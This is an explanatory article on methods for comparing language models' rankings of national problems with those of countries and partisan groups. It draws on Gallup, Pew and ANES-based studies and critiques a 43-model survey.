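# Which populations' issue priorities language models most resemble

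## What an issue priority is and how a model's is compared with a population's

An issue priority is the importance that a person or group attaches to one problem relative to others. For example, someone might rank inflation above crime, and both above climate change. Pollsters have measured the priorities of countries since the 1930s, when George Gallup developed what became the standard question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) count more than 450 surveys that had used the question since 1950.

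A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will also answer Gallup's question, rank a list of problems or split an imaginary budget between them. Researchers can then compare its answers with those of Nigerians, pensioners or Green voters to see which group it most resembles. People use these models to draft policy memos, and some use them in place of survey respondents, so the work can reflect a model's ordering of problems even if nobody asked for one.

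Many researchers expect language models to lean toward Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, since so much of the training text comes from them. But much of the evidence cited for this lean measures opinions about issues rather than priorities.

### Two voters who agree about climate change

Two voters might want the same carbon tax and the same closing date for the last coal plant, but one ranks climate first among ten problems facing the country and the other ranks it tenth. They have the same issue position (or stance), meaning what a person wants done about a problem, so they would give the same answers to a survey about climate policy. They differ in issue priority, meaning how important a person considers a problem relative to others. The first voter may well change parties over the coal plants, while the second would give up the closing date for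 a shorter hospital queue.

Political scientists distinguish a party's priorities from its positions because priorities can affect outcomes such as which coalition forms. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, imagine three parties, none with a majority, that disagree about economic and social policy. Even if every party's positions stay fixed, any of the three possible two-party coalitions can form, depending on how much each party cares about the two subjects.

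The standard model of voting keeps the two quantities in separate terms. In the version that Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out, a voter's satisfaction U with a politician is, in its simplest form,

U = a + B · Σⱼ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|

where Sⱼ is the voter's position on issue j, Qⱼ is the politician's position, and bⱼ is the weight the voter gives that issue. The weights add up to 1, and B is negative, so distance on a heavily weighted issue costs the politician most. Positions are the S's and priorities are the b's. A researcher could collect a model's S on a thousand questions and still know nothing about its b.

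Political scientists often call the b's "salience weights". It is less confusing to use "salience" only for attention, meaning how much an issue comes up in the news, in training text or in someone's thoughts, because people can hear about a problem often and still rank it low.

Wlezien points out that an issue has to be both important and a problem to count as an "important problem" in Gallup's question. He treats this as roughly the issue's importance, bⱼ, multiplied by the gap between what the voter wants and what the voter has. The *most* important problem is the issue where that product is largest, so someone who cares most about national defence won't name it in a year when the country feels safe. His data support this. Between 1973 and 2000, Americans named the economy more often when leading economic indicators worsened, and foreign affairs more often when dislike of Russia was high.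 Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question doesn't help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found very similar answers to both versions and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

A country's survey answers shift from month to month with its economy, while a language model without access to the news answers from text that ends at some earlier date. Part of any gap between them may come from this difference in dates.

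### Ways of asking

Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers to an open question, where respondents name a problem in their own words. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly gave about 900 American adults one of four versions. When asked about the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. With "the world" in place of "the country", the figures were 32% and 7%. With "the world in the future", they were 21% and 14%. The fourth version asked which problem would become the world's most serious if nothing was done about it. In that version, 10% named the economy and 25% named the environment, which was the most common answer.

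The groups differed only in the question they were asked. So a researcher who asks a model about the world's biggest problem, and compares its answer with what people said about their own country, will find the model much more concerned about the environment than the public is. The difference in wording alone could explain that gap.

Open answers also need sorting before they can be counted. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, the most frequent term, "inflation", came from only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents. The economy may lead by a wide margin if pollsters group "inflation", "prices", "jobs" and "the economy" into one category, but another problem might rank first if they count each term separately. Pollsters can avoid the sorting with a fixed list, but then respondents can choose only among the problems the pollsters thought to include, and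 as Poynter (2017) notes, the resulting list of problems is shorter.

With a fixed list, one can ask for a rating of each issue, a ranking, a choice within each pair, or a division of a budget. Benoit and Laver tried all of these on the same task. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read 246 party manifestos from 21 European countries and judge how much weight each party gave to six issues. (These are the parties' priorities as a model reads them, so the study is evidence about the formats and says nothing about what Gemini itself puts first.)

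Free ratings out of ten distinguished least clearly between issues. More than half of them gave three or more issues the same score. The format lets a model rate everything as very important, and people do the same. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) recommends replacing rating scales where the items are all so popular that respondents stop distinguishing between them. Ratings also shrink the gaps between issues. Gemini's average rating was 4.75 for immigration, about half its 9.53 for economic policy. When Benoit and Laver required the scores to add up to 1, immigration got 0.06, less than a fifth of the 0.32 for economic policy. Three-way ties fell to just under 21%.

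That budget has its own weakness, because every share depends on what else is on the list. If a seventh issue is added, its share has to come out of the other six. Adding an issue to a ranking leaves the old issues in the same order, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Paired comparison has a similar fault, since a weight of 0.20 against 0.19 gives the same result as 0.40 against 0.01. Benoit and Laver suspect that this is why the method did worst for them. Its average correlation with the judgments of country experts was 0.27, compared with 0.43 for ratings, 0.45 for rankings and 0.48 for the budget. The budget's correlation rose to 0.63 once they rescaled the experts' scores to add up to 1 as well, though they could do this for only 72 of the manifestos.

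Researchers should ask the people and the model in the same format. The political scientists at Good Authority say that no universally accepted method exists.

### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular manner of its own. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. An operator, such as a company that puts the model into its app, can also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. These instructions change the model's answers without retraining it.

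A population's priorities could enter a model at each stage of training. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an Anthropic model that learned mostly from English text. North Americans supplied most of the human feedback on its helpfulness. A short list of written principles guided the rest of its post-training, and some of them encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

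It also matters whether the prompt assigns the model a persona. A default answer is what the model gives when the prompt supplies no identity, country or political camp to speak for. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as, say, a Russian or a Democrat. Only the default answer is evidence about the model's own priorities, since the persona answer is closer to a test of what the model has learned about Russians or Democrats.

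Either way, one reply is not enough, because the same question can produce "the economy" on one run and "corruption" on the next. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a researcher asks a hundred times and seventy replies name the economy, the economy's share is 0.70. Where the developer exposes the probabilities, the researcher can read them directly instead of repeating the question. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave models multiple-choice questions from American polls, recorded the probability of each answer letter, and rescaled these to add up to 1.

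To calculate the human shares, researchers count the respondents who chose each option and weight them so that the sample matches the population. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, builds its human distributions this way. These shares can then be compared with the model's, although the two are not quite equivalent. A human share of 0.23 means that 23 in a hundred people chose an option, while a model's share of 0.23 means that the same system chose it in 23 of a hundred runs.

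Researchers can also ask a model directly what percentage of the public would pick each option, instead of sampling individual answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on six matched base and post-trained models, using American poll questions. Base models came closer to the public when the researchers added up individual answers, while post-trained models were generally better at stating the percentages. Accurate estimates show knowledge about the public, but the model's own default answers could still be very different from the public's.

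### Four ways to score the likeness

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the issues. With n issues, no ties, and d the difference between an issue's place in one list and its place in the other,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

Total variation distance uses the shares themselves. If p and q are the two lists of shares,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

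The measure is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two lists to match, and it runs from 0 to 1.

The large survey comparisons use two other scores. Santurkar and colleagues start from the Wasserstein distance W, the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. For a question with N ordered options, they score

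similarity = 1 − W(p, q) / (N − 1)

and average over all the questions. Their reason is that survey options often form a scale. Suppose everyone in a country answers "a great deal", and one model always picks "a fair amount" while another always picks "not at all", at the far end of a four-point scale. Total variation is 1 for both, as if they were equally wrong. The Wasserstein score is 0.67 for the near miss and 0 for the other.

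Durmus and colleagues average 1 − JS(p, q), where JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) writes it out as

JS(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), with m = ½(p + q) and KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m)

To calculate the distance, one measures how far each list lies from the midpoint between them, averages the two results and takes the square root. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1. It ignores the order of the options, and *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this as its reason for using it on Durmus and colleagues' questions, whose options generally have no order.

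Issues have no order either. Corruption isn't two steps beyond safety, for example, so the Wasserstein score can't be used for most-important-problem answers. The other three scores can be used, but they can give very different results. The invented example below shows the percentage of answers that name each problem.

| | Economy | Safety | Climate | Corruption | Rank correlation with model | Total variation from model |
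|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | | |
| Population A | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Population B | 65 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Population A has the model's order exactly, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. In population B, corruption and safety have changed places. Each of them is two places off, Σ d² is 8, and ρ is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. By rank correlation the model is A's twin. But A is a country where the four problems come out nearly level, and the model names the economy 70% of the time. Forty-two answers in a hundred would have to change to turn the model into A, and only fifteen to turn it into B. The Jensen-Shannon score sides with total variation: 0.78 for B and 0.62 for A. (The Wasserstein score for B is 0.89 with the issues in the table's order, and 0.95 if corruption moves to second place in the list. Nothing has changed except the layout.)

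Which population the model is closest to depends on what one wants to know. The order of issues matters for what the model would deal with first, second and third, and the shares matter for how much of its concern goes to each. For single-answer questions, the shares are usually the safer guide. Population A's order rests on gaps of two points, which is less than the margin of error in a poll of a thousand people, so the order might be different next month. Rank correlation also varies widely by chance when lists are short, so a random ordering of four issues will give 0.8 or higher one time in six. A finding about the "closest" country deserves more trust when it holds for both order and shares.

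### What can spoil the comparison

Models sometimes decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the main score and compare them separately. This works when refusals are rare, as with some of their models, which refused only 1 or 2% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but much less well when refusals are common. If a model declined nine times in ten and named the economy the tenth time, dropping its refusals would make it appear to name the economy every time. People also leave questions blank, and they do so more often when they have to answer in their own words, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

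Question wording and the order of the options can affect models' answers as well as people's. Pew Research Center warns that the choice, description, number and order of options can all influence how people answer. Researchers testing a model usually guard against this by repeating the whole exercise with reworded prompts and shuffled options, as Santurkar and colleagues did, and keeping only the results that stay consistent.

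Answer collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time to a question that would divide a human population, is the more serious problem because shuffling does not remove it. Santurkar and colleagues found that one post-trained OpenAI model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, which is close to a priority question. Their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while the share of people who chose it was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia.

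When a model's answers collapse onto one issue, the closest country is the one where the largest share of people named that issue, however everyone else there answered. For example, if a model always names the economy, its total variation distance from any population is 1 minus the share of people who named the economy, and its Jensen-Shannon distance also depends only on that share.

Persona prompts don't reliably restore the missing variety. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) gave three models up to 500 German personas each and asked them a question that does measure priorities. It came from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, and lets respondents pick at most two issues from a list of sixteen. In two of the models, no simulated German named immigration, though 23% of real Germans did. In all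 three, no simulated German named government debt, which 12% of real Germans named. When Doudkin asked instead for the likelihood of each option, every issue got some likelihood, but the fit became worse in two of the models because their likelihoods added up to 620 and 760 points, compared with 192 for people's actual choices. Scaling the totals down fixed the fit. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, although his results count against the way that industry usually validates them.

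A model's distance from a population is hard to interpret without knowing how far human populations are from each other. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measures both kinds of distance on the World Values Survey, which covers values and positions more than priorities. He rescales the answers to run from 0 to 1 and takes the average squared difference. This is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. One small Mistral model was 0.022 from the American public, about the distance between two Western countries, when it reasoned before answering and its replies were sampled. With the same kind of prompt, but always choosing the most probable next word, the same model was 0.188 away, well over twice the distance between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples per question and using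 more than one measure.

Santurkar and colleagues made the same kind of check within one country and found that each of their 60 American demographic groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. In the invented example, populations A and B are 0.37 apart, so a model that is 0.15 from B and 0.42 from A really is nearer to B in its shares. If the populations were 0.03 apart, the ranking between them would be mostly noise.

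## What people in different countries and political camps put first

Gallup has asked Americans to name their country's most important problem for about ninety years. *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports Gallup's first attempt to ask the question globally, in 107 countries and territories between March and October 2025. Interviewers reached a random sample of about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each place, by phone or in person, and asked, "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" People replied in their own words, and Gallup sorted the replies into 12 categories. The question measures people's priorities rather than their positions on issues. Because people in every country answered the same question, it is probably the best human benchmark for a model's default answer.

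### Mostly the economy, except in America

In the median country, 23% of adults named the economy. The median was 10% for work, 8% for politics and government, and 7% for safety. Food and shelter, health, social issues such as racism, and the environment (which includes climate change) each had a median of 3%. The median was 2% for education, 1% each for immigration and infrastructure, and less than 1% for the media.

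The economy came first or tied for first in 71 countries, and politics came first in nine, including the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*. In other countries, a war or a shortage can outweigh other concerns. In Ukraine, 83% named safety, as did 71% in Israel, and no other problem reached 10% in either country. In Ireland, 49% named the cost of food and shelter, which Gallup links to the country's housing crisis.

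About a third of Americans named politics, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Only Taiwan, at 50%, was clearly higher. A model that reflects present-day American concerns should therefore name politics, while one that names the economy resembles most of the world. But Americans used to mention government less often. *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in Gallup's monthly U.S. poll, mentions of government averaged 10% between 2000 and 2016 but 27% in the year after Donald Trump returned to office. A model trained mostly on older text may reflect those earlier American priorities.

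Answer collapse can make comparisons with these figures misleading. If a model always names the economy, and the researcher counts food and shelter as economic, the model will most closely match Malawi, Venezuela or Bolivia, the three countries at the top of Gallup's list. If it always names safety, it will most closely match Ukraine. Neither result would mean that the model had learned its priorities from those countries.

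### Rich and poor countries, young and old people

People's priorities differ widely with national wealth. In low-income countries, a median of 38% named either the economy or the cost of food and shelter, compared with 21% in high-income countries. The share naming work was 13% in low-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 4% in high-income countries. The share naming politics rose from 5% in low-income countries to 14% in high-income ones. Answers were also more varied in high-income countries, where a median of 28% chose one of the seven smaller categories, such as health, education or immigration.

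Some rich countries name economic concerns about as often as poorer ones. The Associated Press puts Ireland's combined figure for the economy and affordability at 57%, similar to the figures for Nigeria, Zambia and Egypt. A researcher who finds a model closest to Nigeria on this measure should check Ireland before concluding that the model has the priorities of a poor country. Concern about immigration also varies by country. The median is 1%, but 21% of people in the United Kingdom named it, and Gallup found little relationship between concern about immigration and the number of immigrants a country has.

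Recent GDP growth hardly predicts how many people name economic issues (a correlation of 0.11). How comfortably people say they live on their household income predicts it much better (−0.43). A language model has no living expenses, so when it also names economic issues, financial strain can't be the reason.

Differences between demographic groups are smaller. After adjusting for other characteristics, Gallup found that 34% of people under 35 named economic issues, against 30% of those aged 55 and over. The figures were 35% for women and 31% for men. Worldwide, these four-point gaps are too small to show whether a model answers more like women or men, or more like younger or older people. But the gap between women and men reaches 14 points in Niger and at least 10 points in several other poor countries.

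Age matters more in the English-speaking rich countries. In New Zealand, 49% of younger adults named economic issues, compared with 26% of the oldest, according to Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem*. About a third of young Americans named economic issues, compared with 13% of those 55 and over. Americans over 35 were about twice as likely as younger ones to name politics. Americans with little confidence in institutions such as the courts and the military were also more likely to name politics, at 41% compared with 21% of those who trust most of these institutions.

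### When the question is about the world

The environment's 3% looks low beside surveys such as the UN's People's Climate Vote, which ask about climate alone and don't make anyone choose it over prices or jobs. Gallup's wording also matters, because it asked about "your country" rather than the world.

*Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge as the Public's Most Urgent Global Threats* reports a survey by the polling firm GlobeScan, which asked people in 33 countries and territories how serious a list of global problems was and which were most important to address. War and conflict, climate change, and extreme poverty ranked highest on both questions. The economy, in the ordinary sense of prices and wages, wasn't in that top tier. Some of the difference from Gallup's results must come from the format, since GlobeScan's respondents chose from a list and Gallup's didn't. But Yeager and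 colleagues found a similar shift when they changed only the scope of the question, so the word "world" probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

In GlobeScan's regional results, climate change most often ranks first in parts of Asia-Pacific, while war tends to rank highest in Europe. Extreme poverty is especially prominent in North America, as it is in many African and Latin American countries. These results complicate the idea that worrying about the climate is a Western habit. Putting climate first among the world's problems is therefore not enough to make a model resemble Americans.

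Climate does not always come first when polls ask about the world's problems. In 2021 the pollster Ipsos asked nearly 20,000 people in 28 countries to rank the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments agreed to meet by 2030. Each person ranked eight goals, drawn at random from 16, by how urgently the world should deal with them. In Ipsos' *Global public ranks ending hunger and poverty and ensuring healthy lives*, ending hunger came first in 20 countries, and ending poverty and good health came first in four each. Climate action reached the top three only in Great Britain, where it was third. Corruption came first among the world's problems, with 21%, across 65 countries in Gallup International's *World's Most Important Problem* (2013). Gallup International is an association unrelated to Gallup.

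A few months after the ranking of the goals, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries to pick the three topics that worried them most in their own country (*What Worries the World*, 2021). Covid-19 came first with 36%, followed by unemployment (32%), poverty and inequality (31%) and corruption (30%). Climate change got 14%. The list of 18 topics included childhood obesity but not hunger, which had ranked first among the goals in the spring.

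Ipsos warns that its online samples in 12 of the 28 countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, were more urban, more educated or better off than the general population. A model that matches those samples may therefore match only the people in each country who are online. Gallup's phone and face-to-face interviews better represent everyone else.

The format of a survey question can change which issue people put first, even within one country and one month. In February 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked American voters to name the most important issue in their own words, and Republicans put immigration (30%) ahead of the economy (26%). When it offered a list later that month, Republicans put the economy (32%) well ahead of immigration (20%). The contrast is even bigger for healthcare, which 4% of Americans named as the top problem in Gallup's February poll. When Gallup had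 people rate their worry about each issue in turn, nearly 85% were at least somewhat worried about healthcare, more than about any other issue (Washington Examiner, *Healthcare overtakes economy as top voter worry in Gallup poll*, 2026).

### Republicans and Democrats

Between October 2023 and May 2025, the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked 10,492 Americans to name the "single most important problem" facing the country. The center lists the ten most frequent terms for each party in each of six waves. "Inflation" and "economy" were on both parties' lists every time. Democrats repeatedly named climate change, healthcare, guns, democracy and racism. Republicans repeatedly named immigration, illegal immigration and border security, and they named corruption more often than Democrats did. Between 1.9% and 3.9% of Democrats named climate change, and between 2.6% and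 5% of Republicans named "immigration". These percentages are small because the center counted exact terms without merging them.

The split looks much wider in a ratings survey from October 2026. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covers 16 issues and gives the share of each party's voters who call each one very important to their vote. Environment and climate policy is very important to 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters, while violent crime is very important to 37% of Democratic voters and 64% of Republican voters.

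Democrats give higher importance ratings than Republicans on 12 of the 16 issues, and their average across the list is 59%, against 46% for Republicans. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports the same tendency in Gallup's data. Part of a 13-point gap on any single issue may therefore come from Democrats' higher ratings overall. Ranking the issues within each party removes that problem, and the parties still differ on climate policy, which is fifth for Democrats and fourteenth for Republicans, and on immigration, which is tenth for Democrats and second for Republicans. The future of democracy has a 16-point gap in ratings but ranks second for one party and third for the other.

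Limiting the number of choices has a similar effect. Rowland's *Poll* describes an October 2026 survey for the news service The Center Square in which respondents picked three issues from 21. Inflation came first among Democrats (47%), Republicans (45%) and independents (48%). Illegal immigration was one of the three picks for 30% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats.

Some partisan differences depend on who is in power. In February 2026, 44% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans told Gallup that government was the top problem. Frank Newport of Gallup told the Associated Press that this concern rises in one party when the other holds office. Concern about the economy may follow the same pattern. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democratic voters who called the economy very important rose from 65% in 2022, under Joe Biden, to 88% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 92% to 82%. So a model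 that emphasises bad government or a bad economy doesn't necessarily lean left or right, because it could just have learned from text that the opposition wrote.

Two people can also name the same problem and want opposite things done about it. Mentions of immigration in Gallup's polling rose from 10% to 20% between January and February 2026, after federal agents killed two American citizens during enforcement operations. Mentions rose in both parties, but Republicans mostly meant illegal crossings and border security, while Democrats mostly meant the government's treatment of immigrants. Gallup files both answers under "immigration", so a model that gives the same one-word answer could match either party's priority, and the answer wouldn't show the model's position.

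### Forty-one problems and three questions

Open-ended questions can't show whether left and right disagree about how bad problems are or about how often they happen. In *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023) tried to separate the two with an experiment on 1,763 people in the United Kingdom and 2,304 in the United States.

They took 41 problems from newspapers of different political leanings, ranging from mass shootings to graffiti. Each respondent saw six random pairs and chose the worse problem in each pair, or answered that the two were about the same. Chance decided which of three questions a respondent got:

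- Which is worse, with each problem described as a single event ("A young person is killed by a gang")?
- Which is a worse problem in the respondent's country, with each described as something that happens to many people?
- Which should be the higher priority for the government to fix?

They reason that each question adds a factor to the one before it. A problem's severity for society is roughly the badness of one case multiplied by the number of cases. Its priority for government is that severity multiplied by how much the government can do about it. Someone can think a murder is far worse than a price rise and still consider inflation the bigger national problem because it affects everybody.

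To turn the choices into an order, Lauderdale and Blumenau used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives every problem j a score αⱼ and treats a choice between problems j and k as depending on

αⱼ − αₖ + ε

where ε is random variation. A result above an upper cut-off means that the person picks j, below a lower cut-off k, and in between "about the same". The method then finds the scores that best fit everyone's choices, so it can rank all 41 problems although nobody compared more than six pairs.

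People's rankings differed across the three questions. Averaged over the two countries, a death from a shark attack ranks 13th of 41 as a single event and last as a national problem. Rising prices rank 20th as a single event, second as a national problem and first as a priority for government.

The main result is how strongly the left's and right's scores correlate. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sides score the problems in the same proportions.

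| | Single event | Problem for the country | Priority for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, left and right | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| US, liberals and conservatives | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

American liberals and conservatives agree about single events nearly as much as the British left and right do. Their agreement falls by half on questions about the country or the government, but British agreement does not. Illegal immigration ranks first of 41 priorities for American conservatives and 35th for American liberals. It ranks third for the British right and 20th for the British left.

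The two low American correlations are imprecise, with an uncertainty of 0.16 each. By a rough calculation, the difference between the countries is reasonably solid for government priority, at about two and a half times its uncertainty. For national severity it is a little under twice its uncertainty and would benefit from replication. Lauderdale and Blumenau found the same pattern when they grouped people by past vote instead of ideology.

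They suspect that beliefs about frequency cause much of the American division. Left and right in Britain largely agree on how common the problems are (a correlation of 0.82), while Americans agree less (0.56). Disagreement among Americans also grows most between the first question and the second on the problems whose frequency they dispute most. This pattern fits their suspicion, but different people answered the frequency and severity questions for any given problem, so the experiment can't show that one belief leads to the other. They propose partisan news as an explanation but didn't test it.

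Jokinsky, Lipsmeyer and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way in *Look Over There. Where?*. They studied most-important-problem answers over time and found that American subgroups were remarkably consistent, with concerns that moved in parallel after economic and international shocks. Both findings can be right. Lauderdale and Blumenau object that the open question collects broad answers on which everyone agrees, such as "the economy", and reveals little about the rest of the list. The division they found is across all 41 problems, most of which few people would name first.

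The wording of a question therefore determines whether a language model's political lean can show up. A model asked which of two events is worse will give an order that liberals and conservatives largely share. Asking it what the government should fix first is much more likely to show which group it resembles, at least when the comparison is with Americans.

### Priorities that tell groups apart

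Most countries and both American parties put the economy first, so we learn little about whom a model resembles when it does the same. The problems in the table below are more informative. For countries, the table gives Gallup's median percentage naming the problem as the most important. For American voters, it gives Pew's percentage calling the issue very important, with the issue's rank out of 16 in brackets. The two percentages aren't comparable, and the voters' rows shouldn't be taken to represent the left and right in other countries, since the British camps are much closer together. The environment appears only in the voters' rows because Gallup doesn't list it among the problems that divide rich countries from poor ones.

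| Problem | Group that puts it higher | Share in that group | Share in the opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, with food and shelter | Low-income countries | 38% | 21% |
| Work | Low-income countries | 13% | 4% |
| Politics and government | High-income countries | 14% | 5% |
| Environment and climate | Democratic voters | 66% (5th) | 15% (14th) |
| Healthcare | Democratic voters | 82% (3rd) | 53% (8th) |
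| Education | Democratic voters | 74% (4th) | 48% (joint 9th) |
| Immigration | Republican voters | 72% (2nd) | 53% (10th) |
| Violent crime | Republican voters | 64% (4th) | 37% (14th) |
| Size of the federal government | Republican voters | 57% (5th) | 35% (joint 15th) |

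## The American survey question on the most important problem, put to 43 models

The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, gave people a list of national problems in its 2024 pilot questionnaire and asked how important each one was. *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted those questions for 43 language models, along with others about candidates, abortion, immigration and foreign policy. Peng and colleagues, from the same team, later revised the paper as *Beyond Partisan Leaning*. Most of the questionnaire measures positions, but the list of problems measures priorities. The models answered without a persona, so these are their default answers.

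Nineteen of the models came from the United States, 17 from China, five from Europe and two from the Middle East. Those with known release dates, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, came out between April 2023 and September 2024. The team told the models that the questions concerned the United States, gave them a fixed set of answers to choose from, and ran each question ten times. When a model refused, they tried a second wording.

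Adding the second wording made some models much more likely to give a usable answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one 44% of the time with the original wording alone and 98% of the time with both. More than half of its usable answers came from the second wording, and they may not match what it would have said to the first. Claude 3 Sonnet gave usable answers only 27% of the time even with both wordings, so its scores are based on the minority of questions it would answer.

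### Almost everything is very important

The team used the term "most important problem" for a set of ratings rather than for the usual open question. They asked "How important is the [problem] in the United States today?" and offered five answers, from "not at all important" (scored 1) to "extremely important" (scored 5). The revised questionnaire has eleven problems: illegal immigration, jobs, the cost of living, climate change, abortion, gun policy, crime, the war in Gaza, the war in Ukraine, anti-Muslim bias and antisemitism. The first version had all of these except illegal immigration.

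The models' mean score was 4.50. The revised paper describes this as the number of problems a model named in an open answer, but its questionnaire lists the eleven ratings instead. So 4.50 is almost certainly an average rating, halfway between "very important" and "extremely important".

Neither a count nor an average can show whose priorities a model shares. Suppose a model rates six of the eleven problems as extremely important and the other five as very important. Its average is 4.55 whichever six they are, but the model looks somewhat Republican if they include illegal immigration and crime, and somewhat Democratic if they include climate change and gun policy instead. Even the full set of ratings would leave a six-way tie for first place.

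Democrats are slightly more likely than Republicans to give all the problems high ratings. The models resemble Democrats in this use of the scale, but not in which problem they would deal with first.

The first version of the paper gives separate importance figures only for abortion. The average score was 4.6, and about 62% of the models had the maximum score of 5, meaning they chose "extremely important" in every usable run. The models disagreed about what the law should be. On questions such as whether the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman, 14 models always took the Democratic side, while another group leaned towards the Republican one. Models with opposite positions on abortion therefore gave it similar importance, so their positions would have been a poor predictor of their priorities.

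The models' average rating of 4.6 for abortion barely differs from the average of 4.50 for the whole list, so we can't conclude that they put abortion ahead of other problems. To compare their priorities with Americans', we would need their ratings for jobs, crime and the other problems, and Americans' answers to the same questions. Yang and colleagues compared the models with each other and didn't compare their ratings with the public's.

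The list also limits what a comparison could show. It omits politics and government, the problem Americans named most often in Gallup's 2025 survey, so a model could match American voters perfectly on this list and still differ from them on that problem. It also omits healthcare and education, which help to distinguish Democrats from Republicans, while four of its eleven items are about foreign wars or prejudice against a religious group.

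Yang and colleagues also checked whether models from the same developer gave similar ratings. They sorted the models into two groups using each model's ten importance ratings, then did the same with ten answers about which party would handle an issue better. Some families, such as the French company Mistral's models and the Chinese Yi models, mostly stayed together on the party questions, but families scattered across both groups on importance. The researchers take this as a sign that models broadly agree about less polarised subjects. That seems plausible, but when nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, a procedure that has to produce two groups may be sorting the models by small random differences.

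### Partisanship and "engagement"

The team measured the models' partisan positions, rather than their issue priorities, with questions on the presidential race, immigration, abortion and which party handles issues better. The first version of the paper scores answers from −2 to 2, with higher scores for answers that favour Democrats. Asked to choose between Donald Trump and either Joe Biden or Kamala Harris, 26 models chose the Democrat more often, 12 of them every time. Five favoured Trump, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and one of Google's smaller Gemma 2 models, which both chose him every time. The revised paper sorts the models by their positions into centre-right, centre-left and left-leaning groups.

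Most questions in the second measure, which the revised paper calls sociopolitical engagement, don't ask how much a problem matters relative to others. The measure covers foreign policy, discrimination, climate change and misinformation as well as the importance ratings. The foreign policy questions, for example, ask whether the United States should send weapons to Ukraine, and the discrimination questions ask how much discrimination Muslims and Jews face.

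The misinformation questions have even less to do with priorities. The model sees five pairs of statements, such as one saying that Biden legitimately won the 2020 election and one saying that Trump did, and has to pick the true statement in each pair. A model that picks correctly gets a high score and can end up in a group labelled "highly concerned about misinformation", although nobody has asked it whether misinformation is a concern.

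The climate score may also be flawed. One question asks how sure the model is that global warming is *not* happening, and "extremely sure" scores 4. The other asks how worried it is, and "very worried" also scores 4. If the team averaged these scores as listed, a worried model that accepts global warming (1 and 4) and an unworried model that denies it (4 and 1) would both get 2.5. The team may have reversed one question first, but the scoring list doesn't include a reversal.

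Peng and colleagues used the engagement scores to divide 34 of the 43 models into four clusters. The other nine had no usable profile.

| Developer's region | Concerned about misinformation | Balanced progressive | Social justice | Low engagement with global issues | No usable profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Middle East | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Europe | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

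### Does the developer's region matter?

The revised paper's main regional finding is that a developer's region is linked to its models' engagement cluster but not to their partisan orientation. If correct, this would suggest that Chinese and American developers produce models with similar politics and different concerns, but the evidence for both parts of the finding is weak.

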